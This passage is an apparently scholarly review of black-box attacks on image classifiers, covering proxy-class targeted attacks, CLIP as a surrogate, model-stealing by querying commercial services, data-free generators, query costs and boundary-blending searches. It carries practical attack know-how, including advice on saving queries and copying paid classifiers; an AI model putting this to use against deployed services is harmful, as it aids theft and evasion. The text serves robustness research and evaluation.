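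A targeted attack normally raises the surrogate's score for the chosen label, but a surrogate that lacks the label has no such score. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, solve this with a proxy, a class of the surrogate's that the target tends to confuse with the desired one:

1. The attacker shows the target ordinary pictures from each of the surrogate's classes and records the labels that come back. If the target often calls lizards "snake", lizard is a good proxy for snake.
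2. The attacker alters a picture so that the surrogate's features resemble those of the proxy class, and hopes that the target labels it "snake".

The second step trains small extra classifiers, each of which uses the features of one layer to estimate how likely a picture is to belong to the proxy class. The attack raises these estimates at several layers and also moves the features away from those of the original picture. It was compared with a standard attack that raises the proxy class's probability at the surrogate's output.

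The surrogates were trained on 15 of 30 broad classes made from ImageNet, and the targets on the other 15. The attacks used a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the targets returned the label the attacker wanted.

| Desired label | Proxy | Attack on features | Attack on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Snake | Lizard | 56.5% | 12.3% |
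| Beetle | Insect | 32.0% | 8.1% |
| Beetle | Spider | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 2.1% | 1.1% |

A strong match in the first step does not guarantee success. All five pairs were among the strongest matches, but the attack on features sometimes failed to produce the desired label. In those cases, it often caused some other error. With boat as the proxy, the targets mislabelled 59.9% of the pictures but labelled only 2.1% as large vehicles. The starting picture also matters. With lizard as the proxy, the targets labelled 84% of altered monkey pictures as snakes, but only 32% of altered clothing pictures.

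In this test, the surrogate and target classifiers had different classes, but their training photographs came from the same collection. A harder test used ImageNet surrogates against classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Attacks for the Places365 class "campsite" succeeded 59.5% of the time with ImageNet's "mountain tent" as the proxy, while those for "hot spring" with "geyser" as the proxy succeeded only 6.6% of the time.

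The first step uses the target's answers, so the method isn't strictly query-free. Inkawhich and colleagues describe the number of queries as small, but for Places365 they ran all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set through a classifier. An attacker may be able to avoid these queries by guessing the matches or measuring them on a similar public model, because most of the matches are what a person would guess and they changed little between target architectures.

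### Using CLIP as the surrogate

CLIP is a public model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. It can classify a picture into any set of classes described in words by finding the description whose embedding is closest to the picture's. This makes it an obvious candidate for a ready-made surrogate.

Simply replacing an ImageNet surrogate with CLIP works badly. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested three existing targeted attacks against ImageNet classifiers. The attacks succeeded 40.6%, 65.3% and 66.9% of the time with an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but only 9.4%, 11.2% and 28.2% with CLIP. A tester who tried only these attacks would wrongly conclude that CLIP is harmless as a surrogate.

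Their own attack, UnivIntruder, finds a single pattern that pushes any picture towards a chosen class. It needs the names of all the target's classes and a set of public pictures, which may show other things. For each public picture, it computes two differences between embeddings:

- the altered picture minus the original picture
- the name of the chosen class minus the name of what the picture shows

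The attack adjusts the pattern until the first difference points in the same direction as the second, and away from the corresponding differences for the target's other classes. Using differences roughly cancels out peculiarities that the public pictures share, such as a blue tint, because these appear in both the altered and the original picture. The attack also rotates, shifts and rescales the altered pictures and covers parts of them, so that the pattern depends less on fine details of CLIP.

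With CLIP as the surrogate, this attack made ImageNet classifiers return "hen" for an average of 69.7% of pictures, slightly more than the best existing attack achieved with the ImageNet-trained surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 96.5%. These results use a budget of 32/255, at which people could usually see the pattern. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, success fell from 96.3% at 32/255 to 71.1% at 16/255.

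An attacker may not need to train a surrogate for targets with everyday classes. The evidence is weaker for specialised tasks, whose classes CLIP may not recognise. Xu and colleagues report success rates above 90% on such tasks when they replaced the class names with four example pictures per class, so the attacker still needs a few relevant images. Hidden overlap also remains a problem with CLIP. Xu and colleagues excluded ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the public pictures they used against ImageNet classifiers, but CLIP's own training set contains billions of pictures from the web and could well include some of the target's training pictures.

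### Images, labels and reported success

The table compares what each approach needs with the results its authors report.

| Approach | Images | Labels or class names | Reported result | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping (Jalwana and colleagues) | About 1,000 per class | Class names, checked by hand | Accuracy drop of 40 to 61 points with 14 or 24 classes | Not stated |
| Prototypes (Li, Guo and Chen) | Up to 20 per surrogate | Two classes | 31.3% accuracy left | 25/255 |
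| Pixel restoration (Malik and colleagues) | Up to 20 per surrogate | None | 24.8% accuracy left | 25/255 |
| Early layers (Sun and colleagues) | 1,000 | Optional | 17.4% accuracy left, from 67.0% | 25/255 |
| X-ray surrogate with comics (Naseer and colleagues) | An X-ray dataset and 50,000 comics | X-ray labels | 33.7% of ResNet-50's labels changed; noise changed 18.1% | 10/255 |
| ImageNet surrogate (Li, Wu and colleagues) | 1.2 million | None | 28% to 94% success, depending on the task | 16/255 |
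| Proxy classes (Inkawhich and colleagues) | The surrogate's training set | The surrogate's labels, plus the target's answers | Desired label 2% to 69% of the time | 16/255 |
| CLIP (Xu and colleagues) | A public dataset | All the target's class names | Desired label 69.7% of the time on ImageNet | 32/255 |

These results can't be used to rank the approaches, because the last two rows are for targeted attacks and the budgets differ more than threefold. Even Gaussian noise changes more labels at a larger budget. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, it changed 18% of ResNet-50's labels at 10/255 and 47% at 32/255. To choose between the approaches, a tester would have to run them against the same target with the same images and budget, and include noise as a control.

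When the surrogate has little data or the wrong classes, attacking its internal features works much better than attacking its output. This finding has better support than the others because two of the papers compared the two approaches while keeping the surrogate and budget fixed. Attacking features raised the success rate for "large vehicle" from 6.2% to 65.3% in experiments by Inkawhich and colleagues. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, it left the target with half the accuracy that PGD did. A test that attacks only the output of a badly matched surrogate will probably make the target look safer than it is.

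## Using the target's answers as labels

An attacker who can send images to the target no longer has to guess what its classes mean. The target labels the images, so they can come from any source and need no existing labels. Overlapping class names, which caused trouble in the photographs that Jalwana and colleagues scraped, are no longer a problem because the surrogate learns whichever class the target assigns. The attacker still has to choose the images and query the target for each label.

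Most of this research is called model stealing or model extraction, because a good copy of a commercial classifier is valuable in itself. Researchers in that field usually measure how accurate the copy is, but a transfer attack needs the copy's gradients to point in roughly the same direction as the target's.

### The imitation objective

Let T(x) be the target's list of class probabilities for an image x, and S(x) the surrogate's. If the target returns only a hard label c, the surrogate trains on it as if it were the correct answer, with ordinary cross-entropy:

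minimise the average of −ln S_c(x)

If the target returns a soft label, the surrogate can copy the whole list by minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two lists:

minimise the average of Σₖ Tₖ(x) · ln(Tₖ(x) / Sₖ(x))

The divergence is zero only when the lists are identical. Cross-entropy weighted by the target's probabilities, −Σₖ Tₖ(x) · ln Sₖ(x), reaches its minimum at the same point, because it differs from the divergence by an amount that depends only on the target.

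Suppose the target gives a picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. One surrogate gives the same probabilities, and another gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The KL divergence is 0 for the exact copy and 0.17 for the other. With the hard label "cat", the losses are 0.36 for the exact copy and 0.11 for the other, so training favours the worse copy. A hard label also doesn't show that the picture looks more like a dog than a fox.

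### Growing a training set from a few seeds

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed a target that returns hard labels and an attacker with a handful of suitable images. The attacker has the target label these seeds, trains a surrogate on them, and uses the surrogate to make more images. The new images come from the surrogate's Jacobian, a table of how fast each class probability changes as each pixel changes. If D is the current set and J_c(x) is the row of the table for the label c that the target gave to x, the next set is

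D′ = D ∪ { x + λ · sign(J_c(x)) : x in D }

With λ = 0.1, every pixel changes by a tenth of the brightness range. The target labels the new images, the surrogate trains again from scratch, and the cycle repeats. The set doubles each round, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds.

The formula looks like FGSM, but a positive λ moves the image in the opposite direction, raising the surrogate's probability for the image's existing label. Papernot and colleagues got a better surrogate by switching the sign of λ every few rounds. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of their valid range. The negative steps may also help by moving images towards the decision boundary.

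"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" mainly targeted a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained on MNIST for the study, with 94.97% accuracy. The paper built one surrogate from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The target misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM images crafted on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those crafted on the second. About 5 percentage points of each rate would have occurred without an attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 76/255. The 6,400 queries that the paper reports are for the surrogate built from 100 drawn digits. By the same formula, the MNIST surrogate, which gave the better result, needed 9,600.

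The attack also worked on classifiers that the researchers had trained through Amazon's and Google's services, with error rates of 96.19% and 88.94% respectively. The surrogates for these classifiers were logistic regressions, which are far simpler than neural networks.

The number of queries grows quickly when the set doubles every round. To limit it, Papernot and colleagues double the set only for the first σ rounds, then extend only κ randomly chosen images in each later round. For n seeds and ρ rounds, this reduces the total from n · 2^ρ queries to n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With 100 seeds, three rounds of doubling and three more of 400 images each, the attacker needs 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. They report that reducing queries in this way loses little accuracy.

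The method works less well on harder tasks. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes its success as limited to small datasets. This is unsurprising because small changes to 100 photographs never produce a new object or background.

### Sending unrelated photographs

An attacker can also send the target a large collection of ordinary pictures, whatever they show. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tried this in *Knockoff Nets* on four targets that return soft labels, sending 60,000 pictures from ImageNet or from OpenImages, a collection from Flickr. For comparison, they also trained surrogates on each target's own training images, labelled by the target. The table gives each surrogate's accuracy on the target's own test images.

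| Images sent to the target | 256 objects | 200 bird species | 67 indoor scenes | 5 grades of eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's training images | 82.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| OpenImages | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
| Accuracy of the target itself | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |

Shared classes were not necessary. ImageNet contains only 1% of the bird species by name, although it has many other birds, and the surrogate trained with it came within 2.3 points of the one trained with the target's own images. Neither public collection contains any of the eye-disease classes, but the surrogates still reached about 47%, compared with 20% for guessing.

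However, these attackers had a hidden advantage because the targets and the surrogates all started from ImageNet weights, so the "unrelated" ImageNet pictures were the ones on which the targets had been pretrained. OpenImages did nearly as well, which suggests that sending those exact pictures matters little, but the shared starting weights may matter a lot. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the method worked across architectures as long as both models were pretrained. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) re-ran the attack and got similar accuracy, again with an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate.

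A poor choice of pictures reduces the surrogate's accuracy far more when the target's task is difficult. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Pictures from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same parent collection, gave a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset gave at most 66.6%, and MNIST digits at most 37.2%. When the target was instead a classifier of house numbers, it was so easy to copy that random noise gave a surrogate with over 84% accuracy. Papernot and colleagues had found that their surrogates learned nothing from Gaussian noise, but the researchers had only hard labels from the target.

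Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing the pictures as they went along. Their selection program favours categories for which the target gives confident and varied answers and the surrogate does badly. On birds, it needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random selection reached with 60,000, but only when the pool contained the target's own training images. With ImageNet or OpenImages alone, the reduction in queries was mostly small. They describe the final accuracy as consistently better, but in their table it falls from 47.7% to 44.6% for eye disease with ImageNet.

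Hiding the probabilities made copying harder but didn't prevent it. On the 256-object task, copies trained on hard labels kept 76% to 84% of the original accuracy, compared with 91% for those trained on the top two probabilities and 96% for the top five. Copies trained on probabilities rounded to two decimal places kept 99%, so rounding gave the target's owner almost no protection.

### Training a generator to make the queries

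"Data-free" methods use no real pictures at all. A generator network makes the queries, and it trains alongside the surrogate in a contest between the two. In the version by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, one round goes as follows:

1. The generator turns random noise into a batch of images.
2. The target labels them.
3. The surrogate adjusts its weights to match the target's answers.
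4. The generator adjusts its weights to make images on which the surrogate and the target disagree more.

The contest pushes the queries towards whatever the surrogate has yet to learn. If d is the disagreement between the two models, the generator minimises

e^(−d) + 0.2 · L_C

The first term is 1 when the models agree completely and falls to 0.14 when d = 2. Without the second term, the generator might produce images from only a few classes, and the surrogate would never be trained on the rest. The generator therefore receives a class with each block of noise, and L_C is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for that class. The surrogate's loss is used because the target's gradient is unavailable, although the target's loss would be a better guide.

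Truong and colleagues estimate the missing gradient with extra queries. They move an image slightly in a random direction, query the target again, and check whether the disagreement between the target and the surrogate has grown. Using ten directions gives a better estimate than using one, but leaves only 31% of the queries for training the surrogate, compared with 71%. With one direction, the surrogate reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries, instead of 20 million with ten. The estimate still had to be roughly in the right direction. When they reversed it at random half the time, the surrogate's accuracy never exceeded 20%.

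They also replaced the KL divergence, whose gradient fades as the surrogate gets close to the target, leaving the generator little to learn from. Their loss adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The attacker sees only the target's probabilities, but can nearly recover its logits by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of those logarithms. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. The method works because the logits of the networks they tested averaged almost exactly zero. With 20 million queries, the new loss raised the CIFAR-10 surrogate's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%. For house numbers, the surrogate reached 95.2% with 2 million queries, compared with the target's 96.2%.

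"Data-free" describes the training better than the whole experiment. Zhou and colleagues' published algorithm stops training based on the surrogate's accuracy and attack success, neither of which an attacker without real images could measure. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query totals exclude the queries used for tuning, to which accuracy may be sensitive.

### Synthetic images near the boundary

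Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* that earlier generators produced the wrong kind of image for training a surrogate. (This is not the team behind the early-layer attack in the previous section.) Those generators were designed to make the classes look as different as possible, which puts the images far from the decision boundary. There the surrogate easily matches the target's labels but learns little about where the target switches from one label to another.

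They therefore reward the generator for making images near the surrogate's decision boundary, since the attacker can't compute the target's. For an image meant to show class k, the loss is based on the gap between the surrogate's score for k and its highest score for any other class. An image with scores of 5 for cat and 4.8 for dog is more useful than one with 9 and 1. Where the surrogate's boundary differs from the target's, the target's answers can be used to correct the surrogate.

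The generated cat images could all be close to the border with dogs. Another loss therefore penalises the generator if some non-cat classes get much more probability than others across a batch of cat images. This spreads the images along the borders with dogs, foxes and the other classes.

The method also uses 1,000 to 5,000 real pictures, so it isn't strictly data-free. A third network learns to distinguish these pictures from the generator's, and training the generator against this network keeps its images somewhat natural-looking. The table gives untargeted attack success rates under PGD. These experiments used 4,000 photographs of places as the real pictures, and the targets were a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100. DDG is an improved generator method from 2021.

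| Method | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, soft labels | CIFAR-100, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 22.0% | 16.9% | 14.2% | 8.7% |
| DaST | 32.5% | 19.3% | 26.2% | 17.3% |
| DDG | 42.3% | 26.9% | 39.3% | 27.9% |
| Sun, Cheng and colleagues | 77.5% | 75.0% | 64.1% | 61.2% |

Their method loses only about 3 points when the target returns labels without probabilities, while DDG loses 11 to 15. This fits the argument about boundaries, since a hard label is most informative about the target when the image is close to a decision boundary.

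The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Knockoff Nets had 4,000 images here, compared with 60,000 in its own paper. DaST had reached 56.1% in its own tests with soft labels, PGD and the same architectures (a VGG-13 surrogate and a VGG-16 target), although the perturbation budgets may have differed.

The paper's tests of each component are better evidence, because everything else stays the same. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, the attack success rate was 18.6% with a generator trained only to produce the requested classes, and 28.6% when the generator also had to imitate real pictures. Adding either the closeness loss or the variety loss raised the rate to about 50%, and adding both raised it to 77.5%. The paper ranks closeness above variety, but their results differed by only 1 to 4 percentage points across four tests.

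Jalwana and colleagues also look for images near the boundary, but by blending pictures instead of training a generator.

### Agreement and transfer

Agreement is the share of ordinary images to which the surrogate and the target give the same label. Most papers report the surrogate's accuracy instead, which only sets limits on agreement. Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogate was 88.1% accurate and its target 95.5%, so the two could agree on anywhere from 83.6% to 92.6% of the test images.

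High agreement with the target doesn't guarantee transfer, because accurate networks can have very different gradients. A surrogate can also get many labels wrong and still transfer, because its gradient can still be useful. *D-ADD* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the seed-based attacks, which are meant to trace the target's boundaries, and attacks meant to copy its behavior. It says the seed-based attacks produce much less accurate copies.

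DaST's CIFAR-10 surrogate, trained with soft labels, classified only 25.15% of test images correctly. FGSM images crafted on it still fooled the target 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a surrogate of the same architecture trained on the target's own data. The perturbations were the same size for both surrogates. PGD images crafted on the DaST surrogate were less successful, fooling the target 29.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the other surrogate.

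For any one target, though, attacks made with the more accurate surrogate usually transfer better. The table shows every target for which Zhou and colleagues trained one surrogate with soft labels and one with hard labels. The attack is I-FGSM, and the Azure model is a simple digit classifier from a Microsoft tutorial.

| Target | Answers | Surrogate's accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
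| MNIST network | soft | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| MNIST network | hard | 84.0% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 network | soft | 25.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 network | hard | 20.4% | 28.4% |
| Azure digit model | soft | 79.4% | 96.4% |
| Azure digit model | hard | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Attacks from the more accurate classifier transferred better in all three pairs, even on Azure, where that classifier had less information. But the size of the difference in accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the gain in transfer. On CIFAR-10, transfer doubled with a five-point difference in accuracy, while on Azure it rose by 2 with an eleven-point difference.

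When Papernot and colleagues trained nine surrogates with different architectures for the same MNIST target, the more accurate surrogates tended to transfer better. Accuracies ranged from 69% to 83% and transfer rates from 43% to 76%, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation is still 0.81 without the most accurate surrogate, which shared the target's architecture. They nevertheless concluded that there is "no strong correlation" between accuracy and transfer, based on a smaller experiment with three surrogates for a traffic-sign classifier. In that experiment, the surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as the two with 71.42%, or better.

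In the same paper, raising the step λ from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the surrogate's accuracy by no more than 3%, but it cut transfer from 22.35% to 10.82% at a budget of 0.25 of the brightness range. An attacker choosing λ by accuracy alone would have missed this drop in transfer.

Accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to choose between surrogates made by one method for one target, but a poor way to compare methods. A tester should measure transfer directly. Orekondy and colleagues and Truong and colleagues report high accuracies but did not measure transfer, so their results do not show how well attacks from their surrogates would transfer. An attacker could check transfer by using some queries to test altered images on the target.

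### Query budgets

Some methods need several thousand times as many queries as others. The last column shows what the queries cost at $1 to $2 per thousand, which Orekondy and colleagues gave as the going rate for image-recognition services in 2018.

| Method and target | Answers | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, MNIST digits from 100 seeds | hard | 6,400 | $6–13 |
| Orekondy and colleagues, four photographic tasks | soft | 60,000 | $60–120 |
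| Truong and colleagues, house numbers | soft | 2 million | $2,000–4,000 |
| Truong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | soft | 20 million | $20,000–40,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Azure digit model | hard | 20 million | $20,000–40,000 |

Training a surrogate without real pictures takes many queries. Even with Sun, Cheng and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, each training step generates 1,350 images for the target to label, so a million queries would last about 740 steps. An attacker who can download a public photograph collection has little reason to train a generator, unless the target classifies images that look nothing like ordinary photographs.

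Even then, attacking the target directly may take fewer queries. On the Azure model, a hard-label attack that needs no surrogate succeeded on every image, with changes about as large as DaST's and an average of 671 queries per image. DaST used 20 million queries, enough to attack about 30,000 images that way. A surrogate makes sense for an attacker who wants to alter more images than that, or who can query freely now but not later.

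More recent work tries to reduce the number of queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a comparison of 44 papers on copying image classifiers, lists several other sources of query images. One is model inversion, which uses the target's answers to reconstruct images resembling its training data. This helps when the attacker's own images are unrelated to the task. *DeepTracer* (2025) mentions data-free methods from 2023 that use two models together to save queries.

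Attackers can also save queries by using ready-made image generators. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) trains surrogates on pictures bought from diffusion services, whose models turn noise into detailed images step by step. It assumes a target that returns hard labels and allows few queries. The attacker doesn't need millions of queries to train a generator, because the service's model can already produce realistic images. The paper also calls this setting data-free, but the diffusion model's training data, like CLIP's, may include some of the target's training images.

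## Blending images to find the target's decision boundary

If the target labels one picture "tank" and another "warplane", its label must change somewhere between the two. An attacker can mix the pictures and query the target to find roughly where the label changes. Jalwana and colleagues trained surrogates on such mixtures and report better transfer. They also report needing ten times fewer queries when an adversarially trained model does the mixing. But the gains in transfer are small, and the saving in queries is probably closer to threefold.

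### Why labels near the boundary are more useful

On a straight line from one image, at position 0, to another, at position 1, the target might label everything before 0.62 as A and everything after it as B. If an attacker knows only the labels at 0 and 1, the surrogate could switch from A to B anywhere in between. A third label at 0.1 would hardly help, because the surrogate would probably have predicted it correctly anyway. Labels at 0.59 and 0.65 would narrow the location of the target's switch to an interval of 0.06.

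The attacker needs images close to the boundary on both sides. With an A at 0 and a B at 0.65, training tends to put the surrogate's boundary about halfway between them, near 0.33. Adding an A at 0.59 moves the halfway point to 0.62. *DualCF* (2022) describes the same problem of a misplaced boundary for services that return counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that would have received a different answer. These lie just across the boundary, while the attacker's own queries often lie far from it. According to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), one pair of counterfactuals from opposite sides is enough to copy a linear model exactly. A neural network's boundary is curved, so copying it takes many pairs.

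For transfer, the surrogate's gradient also has to point the right way, and hard labels reveal the target's gradient only near the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate its direction at an image x by taking B small steps of length δ in random directions u:

estimated direction = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu) · u

φ is +1 if the step changes the target's label and −1 if it doesn't. When the image is on the boundary, the formula adds the steps that cross it and subtracts the others, so the average direction points across it. Far from the boundary, every φ is −1 and the formula only averages random directions. Chen and colleagues prove that, for an image exactly on a smooth boundary, the expected direction approaches the true one as δ shrinks.

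The surrogate has to learn this direction from many boundary crossings in different places. A single pair of blended images is not enough, because the line between them can cross the boundary at any angle.

### Linear blending

The simplest blend is a weighted average of two pictures, pixel by pixel:

b = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂

Jalwana and colleagues blended pairs of images by taking a weighted average of their pixels, with weight α on the first image and 1 − α on the second. With α = 0.25, pixel values of 200 and 40 become 80. They drew α at random between 0 and 1, made 100,000 blends per class, queried the target for each blend's label, and trained the surrogate on those labels. Mixup averages images in the same way but also averages their labels, so it needs no queries.

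Most of these blends are probably far from the boundary. If the label switches once, and not too close to either end, a random α lands within 0.03 of the switch only 6% of the time, which would be about 6,000 of the 100,000 blends. The blends also look like double exposures, which Jalwana and colleagues consider a second drawback because such images have little meaning.

The target may give a blend of two images a label that fits neither of them. In *Neural Networks Are More Productive Teachers Than Human Raters*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) blended a hockey arena with a golf course, and at a weight of 0.46 their scene classifier labelled the result "baseball field". This matters less for the surrogates in the blending test, which had only two classes, one object and everything else, so any switch away from the object's label marks the boundary they have to learn. Jalwana and colleagues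 do not explain how they converted the target's labels into these two classes.

### Robust-model blending

The second method changes one picture towards another class by attacking a model that the attacker owns. Jalwana and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on their scraped photographs with a budget of 15/255. Call this model K. To blend an image x towards class l, they ran targeted PGD on K:

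xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − s · sign(∇ₓL(K, xₜ, l)))

Here s is the step size, and Π keeps the perturbation within the budget ε. A larger ε gives a stronger blend. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly add what looks like noise, but attacks on an adversarially trained network tend to bring out visible features of the chosen class, so the resulting blends look more natural than double exposures.

Jalwana and colleagues then searched for the budget at which the target's label changes:

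1. Blend the image with the full budget of 15/255 and query the target.
2. If the label has changed, try half the budget.
3. After each answer, try the midpoint between the largest budget known to keep the original label and the smallest known to change it.
4. Stop when the two budgets are close enough, or after about six steps.
5. Keep the strongest blend that still has the original label and the weakest that doesn't.

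Suppose the label changes at a budget of 6.4 brightness levels. The search would go as follows.

| Query | Budget tried, in levels | Target's label | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | changed | 0 to 15 |
| 2 | 7.5 | changed | 0 to 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | original | 3.75 to 7.5 |
| 4 | 5.63 | original | 5.63 to 7.5 |
| 5 | 6.56 | changed | 5.63 to 6.56 |
| 6 | 6.09 | original | 6.09 to 6.56 |

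One query at the full budget and five halvings leave an interval of 15/32, or 0.47 levels, which is 3.1% of the full budget. Four halvings would leave 6.25%. This is consistent with the work of Jalwana and colleagues, who aimed for a difference of at most 5% and found in a trial on 1,000 images that searches most often took about six steps. They do not state what the 5% is a percentage of. If they meant 5% of the size of the change itself, the search in this example would need a seventh query, because 0.47 levels is about 7% of that size.

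This precision doesn't help if the target accepts only ordinary image files, which store brightness in whole levels. Only 15 budgets are then possible, so four halvings after the first query are enough.

The two kept images also may not be similar, even when their budgets are close. The budget limits how much each pixel can change but not in which direction, and each step of the search runs PGD again. If one run raises a pixel by 6 levels and the next lowers it by 6, the images differ by 12 levels at that pixel. An attacker could avoid this by running PGD once at the full budget and scaling that change down for smaller budgets.

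Some searches must fail because the label stays the same even at 15/255. Jalwana and colleagues do not report how many. Each failure uses only one query, so if one search in five failed, the average number of queries per successful search would rise from 6 to 6.25.

### Checking the claim of ten times fewer queries

Jalwana and colleagues used 10,000 robust-model blends per class, compared with 100,000 linear blends, which is a tenth as many training samples. They infer that they also needed a tenth as many queries, but that depends on how many of the six images in each search they kept.

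| Images kept per search | Searches for 10,000 images | Queries | Saving over 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 3.3 times |
| All 6 | 1,667 | 10,000 | 10 times |

The paper gives the number of training images and defines the near-boundary images as the two on either side of the switch, but it doesn't give the total number of queries. The natural reading is that each search contributes two images and each class takes 30,000 queries. If the training set instead includes every queried image, the tenfold saving holds, but only about a third of the training images would come from the closest pair in a search.

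An attacker who has queried the target for labels has little reason to discard any of the labelled images. Keeping only two images per search would discard 20,000 of 30,000. The other images are further from the boundary, but including them should do little harm to the surrogate as long as the close pairs stay in the training set.

### The measured gains

The transfer test used two-class surrogates and perturbation generators with varying input noise. Compared with the attack that makes no queries, linear blending improved the result by about 3.5 points and robust-model blending by 5.1. If the attack without queries caused the 20.51-point accuracy drop that Jalwana and colleagues report for the smaller generator, the drop was about 24.0 points with linear blending and 25.6 with robust-model blending.

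The paper gives the blending gains only as percentages, so it is unclear whether they are relative increases or percentage points. The 43% advantage it reports elsewhere is a relative increase, from 14.33 to 20.51 points. If the blending gains are relative too, they amount to only about 0.7 and 1.0 points.

Chance could explain much of the difference between the methods. Jalwana and colleagues don't report how much their results varied over repeated runs. If they tested each target on about 300 photographs, as their six test classes would allow, a difference of 1.6 percentage points is about five photographs.

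The gain over the attack without queries might have little to do with blending. That attack trained its surrogates on about 1,000 photographs per class with scraped labels, while the blending attack used 10 or 100 times as many images, labelled by the target. Training surrogates on 10,000 unblended photographs per class, also labelled by the target, would have shown how much of the gain comes from more images and better labels.

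The comparison between the two kinds of blending has a similar problem, since it changes both how the images are mixed and how the attacker chooses the strength of the mixture. It lacks a test of linear blends with a halving search. This search would need fewer queries, because the target has already given the photographs at the two ends different labels. No search would fail at the start, and five queries would narrow the location of the label change to 3.1% of the line between the photographs. At two images per search, 10,000 images would take 25,000 queries, plus one query for each starting photograph. If surrogates trained on these images did as well as those trained on robust-model blends, the benefit would come from the search, and the attacker would not need the robust model.

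Robust-model blending may also help for a reason unrelated to the boundary, which is that every blend contains features from K, the adversarially trained model, and a surrogate trained on the blends may learn to rely on them. In earlier experiments, attacks transferred better from slightly robust surrogates. An attacker who has K could also skip the new surrogate and train the perturbation generator directly against K, which takes no queries. Jalwana and colleagues do not report a comparison with this approach. It would be a strong baseline, since Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that plain PGD transferred far better from an adversarially trained network than from an ordinary one.

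Each successful search is already a transfer attack from K to the target, because it ends with an image changed by at most 15/255 that the target labels differently. An attacker who only wants to alter those photographs could stop there, if people still see the original object. A new surrogate is useful for making a universal pattern or altering many more images.

### A halving search along a straight line

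Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, ran a halving search between pairs of images with only hard labels, though the purpose was distillation, which trains one network, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Wang used the search to turn hard labels into soft ones.

The idea is that an image close to the dog region should get a higher probability for "dog". For each training image, Wang searched along the lines to images from every other class, up to 100 per class, and recorded the shortest distance to the boundary. The closer a class, the higher its score. If r is the distance to another class and R is the sum of 1/r over all the other classes, the scores are

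score of another class = (1/r) / R²

score of the image's own class = R / R² = 1/R

Suppose a cat picture is 2 units from the dog region and 4 from the truck region. Then R = 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, and the scores are 1.33 for cat, 0.89 for dog and 0.44 for truck. Wang divided the scores by 0.3 before converting them to probabilities, which gives 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04. The distances show that the picture looks more like a dog than a truck, which was not in the target's output.

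The search improved accuracy only slightly over a cruder method that uses the distance to the nearest image of each class, without a search. It did better in six of seven comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.36 percentage points, and worse in the seventh. The results come from five runs with different random seeds. Moving each crossing point along the boundary, closer to the original image, helped more. For a half-size copy of a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 77.66% without a search, 77.92% with the straight-line search and 78.30% with this extra step.

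These results show that the search works with hard labels, but they do not replace the missing comparison. Wang used the target's own training images, kept the distances instead of training on the boundary images, and measured accuracy rather than transfer. The searches were also much finer. The full method used between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, although a version with about 100 also did well.

### Active Mixup: choosing blends before querying

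The halving search spends several queries to find one crossing. Active Mixup, the method of Wang, Li and colleagues, spends one query per blend and uses the surrogate to decide which blends are worth sending:

1. The target labels a small set of photographs, and the attacker trains a first surrogate on them.
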